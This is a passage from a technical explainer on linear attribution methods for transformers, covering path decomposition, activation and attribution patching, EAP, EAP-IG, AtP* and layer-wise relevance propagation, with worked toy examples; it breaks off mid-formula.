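# Linear Attribution Methods for Tracing Transformer Outputs to Internal Features

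## How a transformer computes, and which steps are not linear

Linear attribution methods explain a transformer's output by dividing it among the internal parts that produced it. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. If a model continues "The parents" with "are" instead of "is", the method lists internal units and gives each a number, its share of the preference for "are". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, use these lists to work out how a model reached an answer, including steps that never appear in its text.

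When an output is a sum such as 2 + 3 + 5, each term contributes the amount it adds. Products are harder to divide, because arithmetic doesn't determine how much of 3 × 4 = 12 is due to the 3. A transformer computes both sums and products, along with a few curved functions. Linear attribution holds some internal quantities at the values they took on one particular input, so that the remaining computation is a sum. The methods differ in what they hold fixed. Some use the model's own gradients, some freeze its gates, and some replace the layers that are hardest to attribute through with sparse substitutes.

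### From tokens to logits

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and of tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream through a matrix and adds its own output back. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), so the stream after layer i is

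r(i) = r(i−1) + attention output(i) + MLP output(i).

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give the probabilities of the next token. Attribution methods usually explain a logit or the difference between two logits, so they avoid this final softmax.

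Attention heads move information between positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, wrote the output of a head at position i in a form that separates where it reads from what it copies:

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j, with A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x).

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j. The attention pattern A holds the weights with which each position reads from itself and from each earlier position, and each row sums to 1. The matrices W_Q and W_K form the head's QK circuit. They produce a "query" at the reading position and a "key" at every position it might read from, and a close match between the two gives a high weight. The product W_O W_V is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies once the pattern is given.

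An odd behaviour of one-layer models illustrates the separation between the QK and OV circuits. Elhage and colleagues found single heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit then promotes both "mind" and "bay", regardless of which word attended.

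The MLP works on each position separately. In older designs it multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a curved function called GeLU to each resulting number, and projects the result back into the stream. Many recent models, among them Meta's Llama 3, have a gated MLP. Each hidden unit, or neuron, takes two linear readings of the stream, g and u, and multiplies them after bending one:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × σ(g)

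and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. At g = 4 the gate SiLU(g) is about 3.93, and at g = −4 it is about −0.07, so a strongly negative g nearly shuts the neuron off. With the gate open, the sign of the activation a follows the sign of u. A neuron then writes in only one direction, forwards or backwards: as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, it adds to the stream its activation times one fixed vector.

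### The four steps that break linearity

In a linear computation, the effects of separate inputs add up. Four steps in a transformer are not linear, but each becomes linear if one value in it is held fixed.

| Step | Formula | Why it is not linear | What remains with one value fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention softmax | A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x) | The stream enters twice, then passes through exponentials and a division | Constant weights A |
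| Weights times values | Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j | Both factors depend on the stream | A weighted sum of the streams x_j |
| Normalisation | x / √(ε + mean of x²) | The denominator depends on x | Multiplication by a constant |
| MLP gate | SiLU(g) × u | A curve, and a product of two readings | A constant times u, if SiLU(g) is the fixed value |

Before each attention block and each MLP reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. The formula in the normalisation row is the one in Llama 3 (ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Older models also subtract the mean and add a learned offset, but only the division causes difficulty, because the divisor depends on the input. The division multiplies everything passing through it by the same factor. However, Elhage and colleagues point out that paths crossing different normalisations are scaled by different factors,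 so their sizes are hard to compare.

Fixing the attention pattern deals with the first two rows. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, once to record every head's pattern and once using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalisation, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens. This is usually called freezing. In practice, researchers freeze a quantity by treating it as a constant on the backward pass, which computes gradients from output to input, and leave the forward computation unchanged.

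Elhage and colleagues wrote that the GeLU kept them from linearising through MLP layers as they had through attention. They studied models without MLPs, although by their count MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Later methods handle the nonlinearity one input at a time, by fixing a gate at the value it took on that input. They differ in which part of SiLU(g) × u they fix, since g and u both carry information from earlier layers.

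### A logit as a sum over paths

With the difficult values fixed, every remaining step is an addition or a matrix product, and a chain of such steps multiplies out like brackets in school algebra. For a model with one layer of attention heads and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues obtain

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j

where t_j is the token at position j, as a vector with a single 1 in it, and h runs over the heads. Each term is one path from a token to the output. The first goes straight down the residual stream and can only express which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Each of the others passes through a head. A second layer adds paths through two heads in succession, and their number grows with the square of the number of layers.

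Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of different lengths matter in a two-layer model by holding its attention patterns fixed and removing all paths beyond a chosen length. Paths through two heads reduced the model's prediction error much less than paths through one, though the team warned that larger models might differ.

A toy model with an MLP shows the splitting with numbers. It has two token positions, a residual stream of two numbers at each position, one attention head H in layer 1, one gated neuron N in layer 2, and no normalisation. The first token enters as (4, 0) and the last as (0, 1). At the last position, H gives weight 0.5 to each token, and its OV circuit copies the first number and drops the second. H therefore adds 0.5 × (4, 0) = (2, 0), and the stream at that position becomes (2, 1).

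The gate of N reads the first number, so g = 2 and SiLU(g) = 1.76. Its other reading adds the two numbers, so u = 3. The activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28, and N writes it onto the second number. If the logit of interest is the sum of both numbers at the end, it equals 2 + 1 + 5.28 = 8.28. With the attention weights and the gate frozen, that splits into four paths:

| Path | Arithmetic | Contribution |
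|---|---|---|
| last token → logit | 1 | 1.00 |
| first token → H → logit | 0.5 × 4 | 2.00 |
| last token → N → logit | 1.76 × 1 | 1.76 |
| first token → H → N → logit | 1.76 × (0.5 × 4) | 3.52 |

The contributions add up to 8.28 with nothing left over. The direct effect of H on the logit, with no other unit in between, is 2.00. Its total effect by all paths is 2.00 + 3.52 = 5.52.

If we delete H and rerun the toy model with nothing frozen, the stream at the last position is (0, 1), the gate reading g falls to 0, N contributes nothing, and the logit is 1. The logit drops by 7.28, which is 1.76 more than the frozen calculation attributed to H. The extra 1.76 is the last token's contribution through N, which was possible only because H opened the gate. Freezing the gate gives H credit for what it sent through the gate but not for opening it.

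A list of paths is also a graph. Its nodes are the units whose contributions are measured, and its edges are the contributions of one unit to another. Whether a contribution is direct depends on which nodes the graph has. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a method from the AI company Anthropic, does not treat attention heads as nodes, so influence that travels through a head counts as direct in its graphs. If the toy's graph left out H, the 2.00 that the first token sends to the logit through H would be a direct effect of that token.

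### What the units should be

How much we learn from dividing a logit into contributions depends on the units we choose. Whole heads and whole MLP layers are few and easy to list, but each does many unrelated jobs across different texts. Single coordinates of the residual stream are not useful units either, because rotating the entire stream and adjusting the matrices around it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons are better candidates because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. This gives the hidden layer of an MLP natural axes, and may encourage concepts to line up with those axes during training.

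For several years, most of the field thought that training mostly did not produce neurons with a single meaning. Many neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) repeated this example in arguing that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. If an attribution assigns 40% of a logit to such a neuron, the reader learns rather little.

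The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, was superposition. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions has to store them along overlapping directions, so reading one concept also picks up some of the others. But polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. If two concepts are stored along the two diagonals of a two-neuron layer, their directions do not overlap, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions of the concepts rather than by neurons.

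A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that has many more directions than the vector has dimensions. Each direction is a learned feature, which ideally stands for one interpretable concept. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to approximate the whole computation of an MLP, from input to output. The dictionary only approximates the model, so part of every activation goes unexplained.

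In 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the case against neurons, which he had helped to build. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field had misread its main examples. In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or the negative side of a neuron) had one main job. He now also finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an old model in which his project at OpenAI had made sense of 1.7% of neurons in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

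These percentages depend heavily on judgment. Cammarata writes that they change with the threshold for weak activations and with what one counts as a single thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Judgment also affects the older, more pessimistic counts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, observe that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity one can see only after learning what computation they serve.

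For attribution on a single prompt, whether a neuron does two unrelated things at the same moment probably matters more than the range of texts that make it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons did this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the same contribution in two unrelated settings, adding the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The result comes from one study, from Anthropic's fellows programme, and covers only what a neuron writes, so it remains open whether a person could predict when the neuron will fire.

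### Testing an attribution by intervention

An attribution estimates how much a unit mattered. The direct check is to change the unit and watch the output. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on an input x and on a paired input x′ that differs in one respect, then repeats the run on x with one activation v replaced by its value from x′. The effect of the unit is

effect(v) = m(x) − m(x, with v set to v(x′))

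where m is the measure of behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", with the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" as m. Their interest is in subject-verb agreement, and since the two inputs differ only in the number of the noun, patching isolates the units that carry it. Patching each unit takes its own run of the model, which becomes expensive when the units are neurons at every position. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients.

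Ablation removes a unit without using a paired input. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. The choice can change the result a lot. In the toy example, suppose H writes (1, 0) on average. Mean ablation then gives g = 1, u = 2 and a logit of 3.46, a drop of 4.82, compared with a drop of 7.28 under zero ablation. Zero ablation is simpler, but Arora and colleagues caution that it may push the model into activations unlike any it normally has, which may account for some of the measured damage.

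Researchers also test whole sets of units. A circuit is a small part of a model's computation graph that is supposed to account for some behaviour, and the same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. Arora and colleagues build one by taking the nodes with the highest attribution scores on 300 training pairs. They then evaluate it on 40 held-out pairs, in the original model with nothing frozen. Write m(M) for the average measure in the full model, m(∅) for the measure with every node ablated, m(C) for the measure when only the circuit C is left intact, and m(M∖C) for the measure when the circuit alone is ablated. Then

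circuit faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

circuit completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 1 for the fully ablated model, 3.4 for the circuit by itself, and 1.6 for the model without the circuit, then faithfulness is 0.8 and completeness is 0.2. Both scores are needed because models often have redundant components. If either of two heads can do the same job, a circuit with only one of them can have a faithfulness near 1. The other head still does the job when the circuit is removed, so completeness will also be near 1, which is a bad score.

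"Completeness" has two meanings in this literature besides circuit completeness. Arora and colleagues also use it for the property that the credit given to the units adds up to the quantity explained, as the four paths of the toy add up to 8.28. Conservation is a clearer name for that property. In work on graphs of learned features, the completeness score measures how much of a graph's influence runs through features rather than through the part of the activations that the features fail to reproduce. A low value is good only for circuit completeness.

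## Estimating effects with the model's own gradients

The methods in this section estimate what activation patching measures, which is the effect of a change on the real model with nothing frozen. They use gradients because patching every unit takes too much compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Gradients give a rough estimate of every unit's effect at once, and the researcher can then patch only the units with the largest estimated effects.

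### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the estimate for language models, though engineers had already used similar formulas to choose which parts of a network to prune. Let M(a) be the measure of behaviour when the model runs on x with the activation v set to a. The effect of patching is then M(v(x)) − M(v(x′)). A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent, gives

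M(v(x′)) ≈ M(v(x)) + (v(x′) − v(x)) · ∂m/∂v

where ∂m/∂v is the gradient of the measure on the run on x, and the dot means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding up. Rearranging gives the attribution patching score:

effect(v) ≈ (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v.

Evaluating this formula for every node takes two forward passes, on x′ and x, to record the activations, and one backward pass from the measure to compute the gradients. Nanda estimated that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than patching attention heads individually in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as long as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one.

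The estimate can be far off, as the toy model from the previous section shows. Suppose the first token of x′ has a 0 where the first token of x has a 4, so that head H writes 2 on x and 0 on x′. Patching H then has the same effect as deleting it, 7.28. The gradient of the logit with respect to what H writes is 6.03, of which 1 comes from the direct path, 1.76 from neuron N's reading u and 3.27 from N's gate. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives an estimate of 12.07. Unlike the frozen calculation, the gradient includes H's effect on the gate. The estimate is too high because H's output raises both factors of N's product, so the logit climbs more steeply as that output grows from 0 to 2, and the gradient is taken on x, at the steep end of that range.

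Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) isolate this error in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, using a product of two quantities that depend on the same input. If X = 3, Q = 4X = 12 and K = 5X = 15, then QK = 180, and setting X to 0 reduces the product by 180. The gradient of QK with respect to X is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so the estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change.

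Scores for parts of the same layer add up. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Nanda points out that scores don't add up across layers, because a head in layer 8 may pass on what a head in layer 7 wrote, and adding their scores would count that influence twice. So attribution patching doesn't have conservation over all the nodes of a model.

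The score also depends on which run the researcher patches. Nanda mostly patches activations from x into the run on x′ and takes the gradient there, which tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer. Patching activations from x′ into the run on x, as in the formula above, tests whether the original activations are necessary for the answer. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, damaging one on x changes nothing, but restoring one on x′ brings the answer back. If both heads are necessary, damaging one on x removes the answer, and restoring one on x′ does not bring it back. An accurate gradient estimate would reproduce these differences, so some disagreements between studies come from the choice of intervention rather than from the approximation.

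Nanda tested the estimate on indirect object identification (IOI), a task common in circuit research. Given text in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives something to someone, the model should predict "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching agreed well with real patching for the outputs of single attention heads, for their queries, keys, values and patterns, and for most whole-layer outputs. It agreed poorly for the full residual stream and the first MLP layer. Nanda attributes this to the linear approximation, which is accurate only for small changes. Replacing the whole stream at one position is a large change, and the output of the first MLP acts partly as an extended token embedding, which has little reason to vary smoothly between tokens.

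He recommended treating the divisor in normalisation as a constant on the backward pass. A patched activation often has about the same length as the original but points in a different direction, so the divisor changes little, though the gradient may imply a larger change. Kramár and colleagues thought this would probably help most with patches to the residual stream. It is an early example of holding one quantity fixed while computing the rest of the gradient as usual.

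Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, which are then tested with activation patching. Missing an important unit is therefore a worse error than flagging an unimportant one, because the test catches wrongly flagged units, but nobody tests a unit with a score near zero.

### Scores for edges

Node scores tell us which units matter but not which units they influence. For that we need scores for edges. Since a node v reads a sum of earlier outputs from the residual stream, a patch to the edge from u to v replaces u's term in that sum with its value from x′ and leaves what u sends to all other nodes alone. The first-order estimate is

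score(u → v) = (z_u(x) − z_u(x′)) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

where z_u is the output of u. The backward pass gives the gradient at the input of every node, and one such gradient serves all the edges that end at v. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLP layers, input and output, so exact patching would take that many forward passes for every prompt pair.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a procedure called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP computes the absolute score of every edge, averages over prompt pairs, and keeps the k highest-scoring edges as the circuit. They compared it with ACDC, an earlier algorithm that prunes edges one at a time using real patching, on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. EAP recovered the known circuit better on two of them.

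It did so even though its scores estimated real patching poorly. On a task about completing Python docstrings, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large as they should have been. The model for that task has attention layers but no MLPs, so MLP gates can't be the cause. Syed and colleagues gradually moved one badly overestimated edge from its value on x to its value on x′. The measure changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start predicted too large a total change, as with head H in the toy.

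EAP's success therefore depends on ranking the edges roughly correctly. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the hand-made circuits used as the benchmark contain mistakes, which makes it a weak one. They suggested using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which did better than EAP alone on the docstring task.

EAP fails completely when the measure of behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which researchers often use to see how far a patch moves the model's whole output distribution. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum when there is no patch. Its gradient there is zero, so EAP gives every edge a score of 0.

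### Averaging the gradient along a path

The same thing happens wherever the function is flat at the starting point. A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose its input is −1 on x and 3 on x′. Patching raises the output from 0 to 3, so the real effect is 3. The gradient at −1 is 0, so multiplying it by the input change of 4 gives an estimated effect of 0. In the opposite direction, from 3 to −1, the gradient is 1, so the estimated effect is −4, while the real effect is −3.

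Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one end with its average along the way. Between −1 and 3, the ReLU's gradient is 0 for the first quarter of the distance and 1 for the rest. The average is 0.75, and 4 × 0.75 = 3, the true effect. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to divide a network's output among its inputs. For input coordinate i and a baseline x′, the credit is

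credit_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂x_i dα, with the gradient evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′).

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x, and m changes at a rate equal to the sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂m/∂x_i. Integrating this rate gives the total change, so the credits add up to exactly m(x) − m(x′), a property called conservation. The proof requires gradients that behave well along the path, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that networks with ReLUs do not always meet this condition.

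Integrated gradients also corrects the doubled product. In the example from Edin and colleagues, the gradient of QK rises linearly from 0 at X = 0 to 120 at X = 3, so its average is 60 and the attribution is 3 × 60 = 180, the correct value. For a product of two separate inputs, such as 3 × 4 = 12, the method assigns 6 to each input when the baseline is zero.

The split is even because the path is straight. If one factor goes from zero to 3 before the other goes from zero to 4, the product stays at zero during the first move, and all 12 go to the 4. The attributions sum to 12 on either path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* supports the straight line with a list of properties that an attribution should have, and later work has found several other lists that also pick it out. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that each of these results fixes the class of methods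 and the path in advance.

Applying the average separately to each node inside a transformer would recover the exact effect of patching that node, given enough steps, but it would save nothing, since every node would need several runs of its own. Instead, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, move all the nodes together by blending the inputs. Their method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. If e and e′ are the token embeddings of x and x′, the score is

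score(u → v) = (z_u(x) − z_u(x′)) · (1/n) Σ_k ∂m/∂(input of v), for k = 1 to n, with the model run on e′ + (k/n)(e − e′).

The change in activation is the same as in EAP, but the gradient is now an average over n blends of the two prompts' input vectors. No text produces these blends, because there is no word halfway between "key" and "keys", but a model can still run on them. The KL divergence also becomes usable, because its gradient is no longer zero at the blends.

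Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the gradient part takes n times as long. Hanna and colleagues found n = 5 to be enough, but five steps still give a coarse estimate. If the ReLU's input moves evenly from 3 to −1, the formula samples it at 2.2, 1.4, 0.6, −0.2 and −1. Three of the five gradients are 1, so the estimated effect is 2.4 instead of 3. For head H alone in the toy model, five steps give an estimate of 8.20 and fifty give 7.38, while the true effect is 7.28. Conservation also doesn't carry over to the edges inside the model. When the embeddings move in a straight line, the activations of later layers generally don't, so the integral that guarantees the sum no longer applies to them.

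Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and real edge patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. For each method they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 where needed. They replaced every edge outside the circuit with its value from x′ and measured the circuit's faithfulness. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's in every case. The gap was about 0.1 for small circuits on a task that requires a war's end year to be later than its start year, and at least 0.2 on a task about capitals and countries.

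EAP did worst on subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet". Its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges in the circuit. The procedure discards such heads, and at 100 or 200 edges it discarded the whole circuit. The methods that scored that edge highly avoided this failure.

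On IOI, EAP-IG did no better than EAP when the measure was a logit difference. Both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while the circuit from real patching soon passed 0.8. On a category-naming task, EAP-IG with the KL divergence beat even the circuits from real patching. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about that result, because a circuit can score well by leaving out components that work against the right answer.

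The reason for EAP-IG's advantage is less clear than the ReLU example suggests. Its scores correlated better with real patching than EAP's did, above 0.8 on every task, but its estimation error was not consistently smaller. Its ranking of all edges agreed less with the true ranking than EAP's did, but it agreed better on roughly the top 50 edges, which seems to be what matters when building a small circuit.

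The study also casts doubt on the earlier evidence for EAP. Syed and colleagues had judged EAP by how much its circuits overlapped with hand-made ones, but EAP circuits can have high overlap and still be unfaithful. Overlap between the circuits for two tasks was just as poor a guide to whether one circuit would be faithful on the other task. The circuits for capitals and for categories shared 58% of their combined nodes, yet the categories circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the categories task.

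### AtP* and the nodes that gradients miss

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind focused on false negatives, which are nodes with a large true effect but a small score. They identified two common causes and developed a method called AtP*, which fixes each one while keeping the single gradient estimate for the rest of the model.

One cause of error in gradient estimates is saturation in the attention softmax. If a head has two attention scores, 6 and 0, the softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.9975. Patching a key so that the score of 6 becomes 0 lowers that weight to 0.5, a drop of 0.4975. The derivative of the weight with respect to its own score is 0.9975 × (1 − 0.9975), or about 0.0025. Multiplying this by the change of 6 predicts a drop of about 0.015, less than a thirtieth of the actual drop. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the softmax is flat, so the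 gradient with respect to the head's scores is almost zero even if the model's answer depends on the head attending to that token.

The query-key correction fixes this by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it. Suppose the gradient of the measure is 2 with respect to the first attention weight and 0 with respect to the second. Ordinary attribution patching predicts that patching the key lowers the measure by 0.03. The query-key correction multiplies the true change in the first weight by its gradient and predicts a drop of 0.4975 × 2 = 0.995.

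The correction for queries takes only one extra attention computation, which combines the queries from x′ with the keys from x to give all the new weights. Keys are harder because each one affects every position that reads from it. Recomputing all T weights at each of T reading positions, separately for each of T keys, would take a number of operations proportional to T³.

Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using a property of the softmax. Changing one key changes one score per reading position, and the other weights keep their proportions to one another, so the new weight depends only on the old weight and the change in score. Their method converts the old weight to log-odds, adds the change in score, and converts back with the logistic function. In the example, the old weight of 0.9975 has log-odds of 6. Adding −6 gives 0, which the logistic function converts to 0.5. The compute required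 is then proportional to T², and the correction takes less than two extra forward passes.

The other cause of false negatives is cancellation. A node's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is −9.9 and the score falls to 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

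GradDrop, the treatment for cancellation, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers. Each time it sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, so any effect that travels through that layer disappears from the estimate. The final score is

(1 / (L − 1)) × Σ_ℓ |score with layer ℓ dropped|.

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the node's own layer always gives 0. Suppose the model has 41 layers and the indirect effect of −9.9 runs through a single later layer. Dropping that layer leaves a score of 10, dropping the node's own layer leaves 0, and dropping any of the other 39 leaves 0.1. The final score is (10 + 3.9) / 40, about 0.35. This is still below the true effect of 1 but more than three times the original score of 0.1, which may be enough to get the node checked. The method needs L extra backward passes, or about half as many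 if one reuses intermediate results.

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation between direct and indirect effects explained the misses that GradDrop corrected. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77. Two of the three most serious misses had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so the cancellation there must have been between other effects, perhaps those of two indirect paths.

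The AtP* experiments used Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Each method was scored by the number of forward passes it needed to find and verify the K nodes with the largest true effects. Ordinary attribution patching beat all the alternatives, which included patching nodes in random order, patching random subsets, and patching blocks of nodes and then searching the important blocks. AtP* improved on ordinary attribution patching. On a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, paired with one about Beijing, most of the improvement for attention nodes came from the query-key correction. Many of the nodes it recovered were keys and queries whose patches changed the attention weights a lot, as expected from saturation.

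This differs from Nanda's result on IOI, where the estimates for queries and keys in GPT-2 Small were good. He used a smaller model and a different task, either of which may explain the discrepancy. When a head attends less firmly, its softmax is less flat, so the ordinary gradient gives a better estimate.

GradDrop had more mixed results. It recovered a few important neurons, but its extra backward passes made it look worse in an overall comparison. It also helped less when scores came from many prompts, because a near-perfect cancellation on one prompt pair is unlikely to recur on the next. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommended full AtP* for single prompt pairs. For many prompts, they recommended only the query-key correction for attention nodes and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

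A list of top nodes doesn't show whether the method missed any important ones, so the paper also adds a statistical check. It patches random subsets of nodes and, for each node outside the top K, compares the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that don't. A significance test turns these averages into an upper bound on the largest effect still missing, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. The evaluation covers only how well a method ranks nodes, not whether the size of a score matches the size of the effect, which matters for claims such as that a head contributed 40% of a logit.

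### Gradient estimates in recent circuit work

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents attribution patching as a way to reduce the computation that activation patching requires, EAP as its automated form for edges, and EAP-IG as a refinement that yields more faithful circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used EAP-IG to score attention heads, MLP layers and individual MLP neurons in models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks. These models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so patching every neuron separately on every example would have taken at least 229 million runs per task.

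Researchers now use EAP mainly as a formula into which they insert a better gradient. Edin and colleagues keep its edge score but change the backward pass. They halve the gradient at products and alter it at the attention softmax, where saturation is one of the problems they identify. Relevance patching (RelP), by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), keeps the change in activation from attribution patching and multiplies it by a coefficient computed with gates, norms and attention patterns frozen. Their baseline is ordinary attribution patching. For circuits made of learned features, they also compare RelP with integrated gradients, which Marks and colleagues used for such circuits in 2024 and which is more accurate than attribution patching but takes more computation.

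These studies make less use of AtP*. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite it as a more reliable version of attribution patching but compare RelP with the plain version, and Edin and colleagues do not include it among the circuit-finding methods they compare with theirs. AtP*'s explanation of why gradients miss important nodes, at least the part about the softmax, has had more lasting influence than its specific corrections.

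The choice of estimator can change the circuit one finds. Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same examples with both EAP-IG and RelP, and the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.36. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP layers shared 23% of their combined members, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks shared 56%. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. At least one of the methods must be ranking many components wrongly, but we can't tell from the correlation which one is closer to real patching.

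## Freezing the gates so that credit adds up

The gradient methods of the previous section estimate how much the output would change if a unit changed. Other researchers want to account for the output itself. If a logit is 8.28, they want to divide all 8.28 among the tokens and units that produced it, without creating or losing credit on the way. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) contrasts the two aims, noting that a gradient shows where a slight change would alter the prediction but doesn't explain the size of the logit.

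### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to find out which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. LRP gives the output credit, which it calls "relevance", equal to the output's value. It then works backwards one layer at a time, dividing each unit's credit among the units that fed it. The governing principle is conservation, meaning that the credits in every layer add up to the same total.

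For a linear layer that computes z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j, each input gets credit in proportion to the amount it added:

R_i = Σ_j R_j × z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j))

where R_j is the credit of output j, and the small constant ε prevents division by numbers near zero. Suppose two inputs add 6 and 4 to a unit whose total is 10, and the unit's credit is 5. The inputs then get 3 and 2. If a bias of 2 raises the total to 12 and the credit is 6, the inputs still get 3 and 2, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1.

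This rule needs fixed weights, but attention multiplies one activation by another, so the original LRP did not apply directly to transformers, as *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out. Early adaptations worked around this. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) computed credit only for attention heads, so it stopped the backward pass at the layer under study. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf proved that adding two activations conserves credit and that multiplying two matrices of activations does not. They rescaled the credits after each such step to restore the total.

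Ali, Schnake and colleagues identified the surplus in *XAI for Transformers* (2022). If we multiply each input of an attention head by its gradient and add up the results, we get the credit of the head's output plus a leftover term. In a simplified case the leftover is

Σ_j 2 Cov_j(q_j, x) · ∂f/∂y_j

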